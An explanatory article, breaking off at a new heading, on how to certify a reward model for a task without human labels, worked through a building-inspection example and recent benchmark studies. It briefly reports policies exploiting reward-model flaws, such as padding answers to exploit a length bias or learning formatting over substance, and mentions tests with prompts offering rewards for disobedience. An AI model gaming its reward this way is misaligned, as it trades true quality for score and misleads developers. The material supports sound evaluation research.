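# Certifying a reward model on tasks where no human has judged an output

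## The problem: accepting a reward model for a task with no human labels

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs in place of a human judge. Developers of language models use reward models because training requires judging far more outputs than people could read. The model that produces the outputs is called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher. In best-of-N selection, the developer leaves the policy unchanged, generates N candidate outputs from it, and keeps the one with the highest score.

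The human judgements behind a reward model usually take the form of comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. To turn many such choices into a scoring function, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

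If A scores 2.1 and B scores 0.9, the difference is 1.2, and the formula gives A a 77 per cent chance of being the annotator's choice. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, which is 0.26 if she chose A and 1.46 if she chose B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all the comparisons.

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. As Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to an offset that can vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 2.1 by itself doesn't show whether a response is good, so a reward model has to be tested on how it ranks responses to the same prompt.

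The formula also assumes that a single number captures what people prefer, that preferences are transitive, and that comparisons are independent of one another and of who made them (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). These assumptions often fail in practice. The first matters most here, because if annotators care about both accuracy and readability, the reward model learns whatever trade-off they made between the two and applies it to any new task.

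### How a task ends up without labels

The source tasks are the ones on which people have compared outputs. The target task is the one on which the developer now wants to use the reward model, but nobody has judged an output from it. A direct label is a human judgement of an output from the target task.

Target tasks of this kind have become more common as reinforcement learning has spread beyond mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortage of labels to the time a person needs for each verdict, which grows as reasoning traces lengthen and interactions run to more steps. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes a typical training mix. Besides problems that rules could check, the developers used 25,000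 general samples. Some had objective answers that can take too many valid forms for a rule to match. The others, including creative writing and instruction following, had no ground-truth answer. For these samples, a generative reward model (a language model acting as a judge) compared each response with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1.

A year later, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped conventional scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy also acts as the judge, guided by written rubrics, and the paper reports using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

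Others have trained reward models without human labels. Fan and colleagues split web text into openings and continuations, treated the true continuation as chosen and continuations from other texts as rejected, and applied the Bradley–Terry loss. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text raised average accuracy on RewardBench v2, a standard test of reward models, by up to 7.7 points. For images, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a scorer to rank a real caption above a copy with one fact altered, such as the color of a fence. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model search for a set of labels that were logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. They trained a reward model on such labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet.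 On average, the assistant matched one trained using production-grade human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

### Which labels are missing, and why

The developers trained these reward models "without human supervision" but still used labels to test them, so the results don't prove that one can do without human labels. Fan and colleagues measured their gains on RewardBench, which has labels. Li and colleagues used one labelled benchmark to decide which layer of the network to read and two more to test the result. For its tasks without ground truth, *MiniMax-M1* describes a benchmark built from several blind human preference judgements, so a task can lack a correct answer and still have human labels.

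Certification is about testing. A reward model may have been trained on millions of comparisons without any evidence of how it performs on the task it will be used for. Even a model trained without human labels can be tested thoroughly if someone labels a test set.

Outputs that nobody has judged also differ from outputs that nobody can judge. In an example of the second kind, Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. Human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time, while a label-free method reached 80 per cent, as good as training on the true answers. The human labels were easy to get but poor, and the experimenters could tell only because the bloggers had stated their gender. A larger labelling budget solves the problem when outputs are merely unjudged, but when people cannot judge them it produces more labels with the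 same mistakes. Many tasks fall between these two cases, and Yang and colleagues note that human evaluators may need help from a model once a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty.

### A worked case: building-inspection reports

Suppose a company has trained a reward model on human comparisons of everyday advice, such as how to get a stain out of a carpet or whether an old boiler is worth repairing. On held-out source pairs, which are pairs of advice kept out of training, the model scores the human-preferred response higher 94 per cent of the time. The company now wants to use it to score building-inspection reports that a policy drafts from photographs and survey notes. It has 50,000 pairs of these reports. No surveyor has judged which report is better in any pair, though a competent one could do so for a fee.

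The company needs an acceptance bar, which sets the largest error rate it will tolerate and how confident it must be that the true rate is no larger. It chooses a maximum error rate of 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. On 50,000 pairs, that allows 5,000 mistakes. If the 6 per cent error rate on advice carried over unchanged, the reward model would make 3,000, so it can do somewhat worse on the new task and still pass. The confidence requirement means that a reward model with a true error rate above 10 per cent should pass no more than one time in twenty.

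The company would be satisfied with a certificate that states a bound on the error, its confidence level and the assumptions under which it holds. It could write one for advice today. If the 94 per cent comes from, say, 2,000 randomly drawn pairs, the error on further advice is at most about 7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, assuming the further pairs come from the same pool. Inspection reports come from a different pool, so the certificate does not cover them.

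Whether accuracy falls in a move of this sort is an empirical question, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides a close analogue. It tested existing reward models on long research reports. The best conventional model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked 68 per cent of 160 pairs correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. The pairs were deliberately hard, with two reports of nearly equal length and fairly similar quality. The reference rankings came from AI judges (language models prompted to assess outputs) that followed detailed rubrics, and human checkers removed pairs on which they flatly disagreed with the judges. The 68 per cent figure therefore can't be used to predict accuracy on inspection reports, but it does show that a good record on general preferences can be a weak guide to accuracy on long technical documents.

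The language model GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, had the highest score on those pairs, at 92 per cent. Even this result would not meet the company's bar, although the score looks high enough, because 13 errors in 160 pairs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate of nearly 13 per cent.

### What "acceptable" can mean

The bar as stated concerns the pairwise error rate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines its complement, accuracy, as the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the order of their true quality. Accuracy depends on where the pairs come from. During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading if the benchmark's pairs differ much from those outputs.

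An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that in 500 of the 50,000 pairs, one report omits a dangerous structural defect. A reward model could score that report higher in all 500, err on 5 per cent of the other pairs, and still pass comfortably with an overall error just under 6 per cent. A company worried about collapsed ceilings would want a separate error limit for severe cases, but evidence about them is harder to collect because they are rare.

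Or the company may care about neither figure, only whether the policy ends up writing good reports. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Razin and colleagues proved that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. If the model ranks two likely reports correctly but scores them 0.501 and 0.500, training barely moves the policy towards the better one. In their analysis, the minimum time needed to achieve a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. They also showed that the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another, because the variance depends on which outputs the policy is likely to produce.

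Experiments also suggest that benchmark scores don't fully capture how useful a reward model is. Li and colleagues trained two scorers on separate halves of one set of altered captions. The two tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations (statements that the image does not support). When the team retrained a scorer on the policy's own errors, captions mentioned absent objects less often, but the scorer did worse on every reward benchmark. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a paper on models that score individual reasoning steps, likewise calls accuracy "an incomplete proxy for downstream utility".

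Training can also reveal faults that earlier testing missed. The MiniMax developers found that their reward model favoured long answers. Their offline checks and countermeasures often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this, so they monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began to pad its answers. Such exploitation can become overoptimisation, where raising the reward score lowers true quality.

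### Two ways in which the new task can differ

The reward model's score of 94 per cent on advice may not carry over to inspection reports, and one possible reason is covariate shift. Let X be the reward model's input, a prompt with two responses, and let Y be the right choice between them. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs X changes, but the right choice Y for any given input stays the same. Here, the responses change from a paragraph or two of advice to ten-page inspection reports with tables. If surveyors and ordinary annotators would agree about every pair, this is the only change. The reward model may still do worse, because it was trained on few documents of that length.

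Under concept shift, the input stays the same but the right choice changes. Suppose a homeowner asks about a hairline crack above a window. One response says that it is almost certainly settlement and that she should fill it and repaint. The other says that a photograph cannot establish the cause, and lists what to measure over the next six months. People rating everyday advice may well prefer the quick, reassuring answer, while a surveyor may well prefer the cautious one. The text is the same in both settings, so it can't show that the standard has changed. Wen and colleagues built a deliberately extreme version of this problem, in which the better of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing when it was prompted only to pick the better poem.

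The two shifts are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Measuring concept shift means comparing the right choice for the same input in two settings, but an input that never occurs among the source tasks has no source judgement to compare. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition then fails because the missing source judgement could take any value. They instead match each target input with nearby source inputs and measure how much the labels differ within each pair. Under smoothness conditions on the model and the loss, the target error exceeds the source error by at most a multiple of the covariate shift plus a multiple of the concept shift.

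The company can estimate the covariate term from its 50,000 unlabelled pairs, but the concept term requires labels from both tasks. Without an assumption that relates the tasks, no number of advice labels can replace the missing labels for the other task.

### Five routes to a certificate

Each of the main approaches supplies the missing link in its own way.

- Proxy validation checks the reward model against proxy labels, which are substitutes for direct labels, such as a defect that someone planted in a report or a repair bill that arrived a year later.
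- Transfer tests hold whole source tasks out of training and measure how much accuracy drops on them, as a guide to the drop on inspection reports.
- Uncertainty calibration uses the reward model's own confidence in each ranking to estimate its error, on the condition that the confidence matches how often it is right.
- Spot-check audits give up on having no labels at all and pay surveyors to judge an audit sample, drawn at random from the 50,000 pairs.
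- Prediction-powered inference combines a small sample of that kind with machine scores on all the remaining pairs, in order to get a tighter bound from the same number of surveyors' hours.

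## Proxy validation: testing against something other than human judgement

In proxy validation, the tester labels inspection reports using known facts instead of asking a surveyor which of two reports is better, then counts how often the reward model agrees with those labels. If the survey notes give a moisture reading of 28 per cent and a report puts it at 18, the report is wrong. A report that passed a roof as sound was also wrong if the roof leaks the following winter.

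Advocates of proxy validation value it partly because a program can mark thousands of outputs overnight. They also argue that proxy labels can be better than human ones. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, describe an automatic checker's verdict as "naturally unbiased by response style", whereas polished writing can persuade a human reader that a wrong answer is right. Where people judge badly, as the annotators did when guessing bloggers' gender, a recorded fact is the better reference.

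### Answers that a program can check

Frick and colleagues built part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from five test sets that a program can mark, covering general knowledge, mathematics, advanced science, programming and instruction following. Four language models each answered up to 500 prompts from every set, 32 times per prompt. Programs marked the responses, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with a reference. Each test pair consists of a right and a wrong response to the same prompt from the same model, so the errors and the writing style are the model's own.

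The best dedicated reward model ranked 69 per cent of these pairs correctly on average, but results varied between subjects. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest, scored 70 per cent on general knowledge and 49 per cent on programming, which is no better than chance.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that programs for marking mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that unit tests are always incomplete. Even a small error rate in the labels can prevent certification. If a reward model disagrees with the proxy labels on 8 per cent of pairs, and 4 per cent of the labels are wrong, the reward model's true error rate could be anything from 4 to 12 per cent. The company could not certify it against a 10 per cent bar, however many pairs it tested.

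A checker also covers only the part of the task that can be checked automatically. The company could write a program to compare the readings and room sizes in each report with the survey notes. The program could not assess whether a report treats a crack with the right urgency, which is much of what a client pays for.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Suppose the company sends out one report from each pair and collects repair bills a year later. If a bill shows that the joists had rotted and only one report in the pair warned of rot, the company labels that report "better". These labels don't depend on anyone's taste, and they can expose defects that a surveyor reading the reports would miss.

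However, the report itself affects which defects owners discover. Suppose 200 houses have rotten joists, and the company has two reports for each house, only one of which mentions the rot. The reward model chooses which to send, and it picks the report with the warning for 100 houses and the one without it for the other 100, which is no better than chance. Of the 100 owners who receive a warning, 80 lift the floorboards and find the rot, compared with 20 of the other 100. The company now has 100 bills, and the reward model chose correctly in 80 of those cases, so it looks 80 per cent accurate.

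Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. The company could remove it by choosing at random which report to send, but some clients would then get the worse one. The company would still have to wait a year, and by then the policy may be writing different reports.

### Errors planted on purpose

A tester can also create a wrong answer by damaging a correct one. She takes an accurate building report, deletes the line about a cracked lintel, and checks whether the reward model scores the original higher. She knows which version she damaged, so she needs no further label. The method is useful for severe but rare errors because she can create as many dangerous omissions as she needs.

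Say the company adds one structural defect to each of 100 reports, and the reward model scores the original higher 95 times. The observed miss rate is 5 per cent, but the true miss rate for faults of this kind could be as high as 10.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, so the reward model narrowly fails. If it had caught 96, the upper bound would have been 8.9 per cent and it would have passed. The calculation assumes that the company picked both the reports and the defects at random.

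Passing would have certified the reward model only on deleted defects. A policy that works from photographs makes other mistakes, such as mistaking penetrating damp for condensation. Suppose 60 per cent of the 50,000 pairs depend on an omitted defect and 40 per cent on a misread photograph. If the reward model misses 5 per cent of the omissions, that adds 3 percentage points to its overall error. Guessing on the misreadings would add another 20, for a total of 23 per cent. To keep its overall error within the 10 per cent limit, the reward model could get at most 17.5 per cent of the misreadings wrong, and testing it on planted omissions provides no evidence about that rate.

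The bound may be too optimistic even for omissions, because planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with factual mistakes, taking some wrong responses from models told to insert subtle errors and others from models that made errors unprompted. Reward models had the most difficulty when all the wrong responses were unprompted. The team still used a mixture because natural errors alone gave too few examples, and reward models' scores on the different versions of the test correlated above 0.85. Planted errors can therefore be a fair way to compare reward models while understating how often each one fails. Frick and colleagues avoided planted errors because, they argued, forcing an error biases both how errors look and how they occur.

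Planting a flaw can leave traces even when the tester is careful. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions. One answer in each pair met the known wishes of the user who asked, and the other deliberately neglected them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for general quality. But simple classifiers given only stylistic features, such as the frequency of words like "the" and "of", picked the intended winner 61 to 65 per cent of the time. The best reward model reached 76 per cent. When the team had every answer paraphrased, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so those models probably did not rely much on wording.

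### Scores on public benchmarks

A developer who can't build a test can look up a reward model's score on a public benchmark. The benchmark's pairs come from other tasks, so the score is useful only if it predicts how well the reward model works elsewhere. Researchers check this by using many reward models to select outputs or train a policy, then comparing the results with the benchmark scores.

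Malik and colleagues did both for RewardBench 2, the benchmark on which Fan and colleagues measured their gains from web text. It has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70 per cent are previously unused questions from real users, so developers are unlikely to have tuned their models to them. Outside the last category, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones. The reward model must score the good one highest, so random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. Most of the labels are themselves proxies. For instance, programs check whether responses follow the precise instructions, and a factuality label is kept only if two AI judges agree on it.

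RewardBench 2 scores predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-N selection. The team had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best response. The average quality of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The team chose a fairly weak generator because stronger ones got so many of their 16 responses right that the reward model's choice hardly mattered.

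The results were different with reinforcement learning. The team trained the same Tulu model in 17 separate runs, each with a different reward model, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Five of the 17 runs appear below.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
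|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels flipped | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking from 16 responses. But it was almost useless for training the policy, which ended up about as good as one trained with a reward model that scored worse than guessing. The reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. The two share a pretrained ancestor and differ only in their later training, but that difference was enough that a high benchmark score no longer predicted a good policy. There was a smaller drop when the reward model was trained on different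 prompts from those used in PPO. When the model lineage and the prompts both matched, the benchmark was useful for little more than ruling out bad reward models, since any score between about 50 and 69 led to a policy score of around 60.

Malik and colleagues found the same pattern on other accuracy benchmarks. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. The inspection company can follow this advice only if it knows which model its policy was built on and can train a reward model from that same model.

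Earlier evidence had been more encouraging. In 2024, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days. A reward model's accuracy on a separate set of human preferences correlated at 0.77 with the rating of the policy it had trained. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team gave more weight to each reward model's worst categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. But with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95, and the team had compared many metrics before singling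 out accuracy.

Later studies of reinforcement learning have mostly found weaker correlations. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models. They measured accuracy on the same prompts used for training and used another reward model as a proxy for true quality. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. It stayed below 0.4 even when they excluded ranking errors that, according to their theory, should not harm training.

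A more task-specific benchmark might help, but the evidence is weak. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling dialogues, had a rank correlation of 0.700 with best-of-N results in counselling, against 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that the comparison used only nine reward models, too few to reliably distinguish the two correlations. The measure of success was also crude, since it scored each selected response by its similarity to what a counsellor had written.

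Ma and colleagues tested only six reward models. Their benchmark's rank correlation with results was 0.257 for best-of-16 and 0.371 for PPO, better than two earlier benchmarks of personal preference but not reliably above zero. The least accurate reward model, at 54 per cent on average, came second in both tests. Ma and colleagues put more weight on another measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain, on which the benchmark scored 0.918 and 0.927 out of 1. That measure depends heavily on ranking the best model first, which this benchmark did. A ranking with the best model first and the other five in reverse order would still score 0.90.

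Even a correlation of 0.87 only helps the company choose between reward models. To certify one, the company needs to know the model's error rate on inspection reports, which benchmarks of other tasks don't measure.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

One explanation for the weak correlations is that a reward model can pick the better response for an irrelevant reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. They used each model to train the same policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

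The written reasons suggest why. In the paper's illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly chooses a sympathetic response over a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic response has bullet points. A policy trained on such a signal can learn to produce bullet points. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons with written comments, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

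Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the reasons matched too. On HelpSteer3, this stricter score correlated at 0.947 with the performance of the trained policies, against 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. The gap was similar on RewardBench 2 (0.924 against 0.382) and on the human preferences from Preference Proxy Evaluations (0.963 against 0.220).

The contrast probably makes the new score look better than it is. The accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between about 73 and 76 per cent, and a measure that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything when the results are noisy. The comparison also included only a handful of reward models, some of which the team had trained specifically to give matching reasons. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded the matches, and humans checked 53 of them. A reward model's reasons are still worth examining before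 it is used on a new task. A model that picks good advice because it is neatly laid out may do badly on inspection reports, where a bad report can be just as neat as a good one.

### Auditing for specific weaknesses

Instead of asking for reasons, one can change an irrelevant feature and see whether the reward model's scores change. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, turned this idea into a formal statistical test.

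1. Take N labelled pairs. For each, use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the two scores into M, the reward model's confidence in the better response.
2. Alter each pair in a way that should leave the right choice unchanged, and compute the confidence again. Call it M′.
3. Take the difference D = M − M′ for each pair. Because each pair serves as its own comparison, it doesn't matter that some pairs are harder than others.
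4. Compute t = mean(D) / [sd(D) / √N], where sd is the standard deviation. Then flip the sign of each D at random, recompute t, and repeat this B times. If the alteration has no systematic effect, gains and losses are equally likely, so the flipped data show how large t can get by chance. If c of the B flipped values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1).
5. Compute the effect size, mean(D) / sd(D), which measures how serious the loss of confidence is. Unlike t, it does not grow merely because the sample is larger.

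The company could try this on 400 of its labelled pairs of advice, adding headings and tables to make them look more like inspection reports. If confidence in the better response falls by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the effect size is 0.2 and t is 4.0. If none of 9,999 random flips produces a t that large, the p-value is 1 in 10,000. Under this procedure, the reward model is unsuitable only if the p-value is below the chosen significance level and the effect size exceeds a tolerable margin. The user has to set that margin because there is no standard value.

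Zang and colleagues ran the test for ten kinds of alteration. Five add emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a stray username, a stray web link or typing errors to the prompt. The other five change the responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text, or translating and restructuring it together. Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm if no alteration had any effect. The team therefore adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised. The standard procedure finds the largest number k such that at least k of the ten p-values are no greater than 0.05 × k/10, and flags those alterations. The adapted version treats alterations to prompts and to responses as separate groups,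 and relaxes the threshold in a group where real effects appear to be common.

The team audited 26 reward models. By its count, 21 were not robust across both groups of alterations on everyday chat. Synonyms and translation did the most damage, and changes to responses generally had more effect than changes to prompts. Confidence was much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, which is discouraging for a company whose task has no single right answer.

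The weaknesses also affected training. The team took five reward models that did well in the audit and five that did badly, and used each to train two policies, one on clean data and one on data with similar alterations. The worse a reward model's audit result, the more often the policy trained on altered data lost to the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation. The training data also contained the same sorts of alteration as the audit, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of change.

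This kind of audit can show that a reward model has a weakness, but not that it has none. The sample may be too small to reveal a modest loss of confidence, and the model may have a weakness that none of the ten alterations exposes. The company could instead test the hypothesis that confidence falls by more than the margin. Rejecting it would be positive evidence of robustness, but only to the alterations tested. Neither test can detect concept shift, because every alteration is meant to leave the right choice unchanged. A reward model that favours the reassuring answer about the crack above the window could pass all ten tests on advice pairs and still be wrong by a surveyor's standard.

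The audit also needs labelled pairs, and the company's only pairs for inspection reports are those it made by planting faults. It could take the 100 reports with a deleted defect, lengthen or reformat both versions of each, and test whether these changes make the reward model worse at detecting the missing defect.

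## Transfer tests: measuring accuracy on tasks held out from training

The inspection company has few proxy labels for its reports, but it has plenty of human judgements on other tasks, which it can use in a transfer test. For instance, it could train the reward model on advice about cleaning and appliances, then measure the model's accuracy on advice about gardens, tenancies and car repairs.

### The case for expecting transfer

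A pretrained model's training text probably included building surveys, complaints about surveyors and textbooks on damp, so the model may already represent the difference between a good report and a bad one. If so, a few thousand judgements of advice only have to pick out the right concept from the many it has, rather than teach it what a good answer is. The same concept should then apply to reports. Holding out whole tasks from training measures how well the concept transfers to them.

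In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2024) compared generalisation with its main alternative, scalable oversight. In scalable oversight, AI assistants help people judge outputs that they would struggle to judge alone. In generalisation, people judge only the tasks they can judge well, and the developer relies on the model to extend those judgements to the rest. Leike admitted that measuring progress on a task without labels looks impossible at first, but replied that developers have other tasks that they can supervise. Transfer tests rely on the same premise.

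Wen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that the concepts are already there. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a dataset D without outside help by searching for the labels that maximize

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. For each example, the pretrained model is given all the other labelled examples and assigns a probability to this one's label, and P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it recover from a poor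 start.

Llama models trained on ICM's labels judged mathematics solutions correctly 77.0 per cent of the time, against 78.1 per cent for models trained on the true labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 per cent. When choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, models trained on ICM's labels agreed with the majority view of four people 68.0 per cent of the time, against 65.5 per cent for models trained on ordinary annotators' labels. Wen and colleagues also made labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. These worked less well as examples in a prompt, which suggests that ICM's labels follow a distinction the model already makes.

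The distinction a model makes most readily may not be the one the developer wants, as with the poems about the sun, and on a task without labels nobody would notice the mismatch. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this kind, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute. In one test, the prompt asked whether a political claim was factually correct, and the answers from nearly every method matched the claim's political leaning better than its truth. In another, the prompt contained a pair of mathematics solutions and a character who agreed with one of them. Adding the character lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for most methods, whereas changing the tense of a solution usually changed it by less than 2.

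### How to run the test

The tester should hold out whole tasks. If she holds out random pairs from every task, she measures accuracy on familiar tasks, which the company has already done for advice. She also has to keep the held-out tasks out of every decision about the model, including its settings and when to stop training, because even a little contamination can spoil the test. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* that swapping 6 of 650 training examples for examples from the test task completely changed the result in most of the cases they examined.

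Answers to held-out tasks can leak into training in ways that are easy to overlook. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models only on easy mathematics problems and tested whether they could guide a policy on hard ones. But they decided when to stop reinforcement learning using a validation set that included hard problems, so some answers to hard problems influenced the result.

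Clymer and colleagues also compare the model's accuracy with what it could have reached. They divide S, the accuracy on the test task of a model trained on other tasks, by T, the accuracy it can reach with up to 650 training examples from the test task itself. A low S/T means that the model had the ability but training on labels from the other tasks did not bring it out. To measure how much those labels contributed, they compute (S − Z)/T, where Z is the accuracy of always choosing the response that is more likely under the pretrained model. These ratios help to explain a result, but the company's bar applies only to S.

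### Evidence from held-out tasks

Clymer and colleagues built 69 pairs of training and test tasks. Some pairs combine two very different tasks, and transfer between them was often good. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned to judge Python programs ranked answers about US history correctly 84 per cent of the time.

Other pairs test for a particular mistake, and the model did much worse on them. After training on Python, it was right 59 per cent of the time on questions that invite popular misconceptions, and 42 per cent when the instructions were to give a wrong answer. After training on mathematics, it was right 46 per cent of the time when the prompt included offers of rewards, such as $100, for disobeying. Models trained on these test tasks scored between 92 and 95 per cent, so the model was capable of doing them.

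One explanation is that the reward models were partly scoring how closely a response resembled ordinary internet text. Across the test tasks, they chose the less surprising response 70 per cent of the time and the correct one 66 per cent of the time. Clymer and colleagues found mixed evidence about the cause. On most subjects, good answers are also unsurprising, so a tester could add many more subjects without discovering the problem.

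The team then selected 15 difficult pairs as the GENIES benchmark and used it to compare seven ways of tuning the model. The best method, which finds a direction in the model's internal activations, scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15. The team chose the pairs partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them, so this result isn't an estimate of how often transfer fails. The models are also several generations old. Among those tested, which had 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger models transferred better between tasks that were merely different, but on average they did no better on the tasks designed to probe for mistakes.

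Transfer from easy to hard problems within one subject has given more encouraging results. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model to check solutions to competition mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3 out of 5. A policy then wrote many solutions to each problem, and the team chose the answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. This was more accurate than a plain majority vote, and the improvement was larger at levels 4 and 5 than at the easier levels. In programming, a reward model trained on introductory problems selected the highest-scoring of 16 attempts at each interview-level problem. This solved 10.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 6.0 per cent when the same policy wrote its single most likely program.

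Reinforcement learning helped less. One policy's accuracy on hard mathematics rose from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent, or about three more problems. With a different training algorithm, it fell to 10.7 per cent.

Transfer can also depend heavily on the underlying model. Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of two Llama models, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger, with the same labels for both. They then applied the classifiers to sequences of computer commands. The classifier scored a safe sequence above a malicious one 87 per cent of the time with the 70-billion-parameter model and 67 per cent of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model.

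*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between subjects. The researchers linked questions, reasoning and answers in a graph and trained a network on the labelled fifth of the examples to predict which other answers were right. The network learned from ten datasets in mathematics, programming and question answering, and its predictions then served as rewards on three new datasets. The smaller of two policies averaged 62.8 per cent on the new datasets, compared with 63.6 when trained with true rewards throughout and 58.8 when trained with the labelled fifth alone. A network trained only on question answering also raised the average mathematics score from 77.4 to 80.8.

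However, these scores measure the policy, and they depended surprisingly little on whether the rewards were right. When the team flipped half of the predicted rewards at random, making them no better than chance, the smaller policy's average fell by only 1.0 point, although adding the predictions had raised it by 5.4 points. A policy can therefore do almost as well as one trained on true rewards even if the reward model is far from meeting a 10 per cent bar. The reward model was right about 84 per cent of the time on unseen examples, but those examples came from the datasets it had trained on.

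### Transfer between preference datasets

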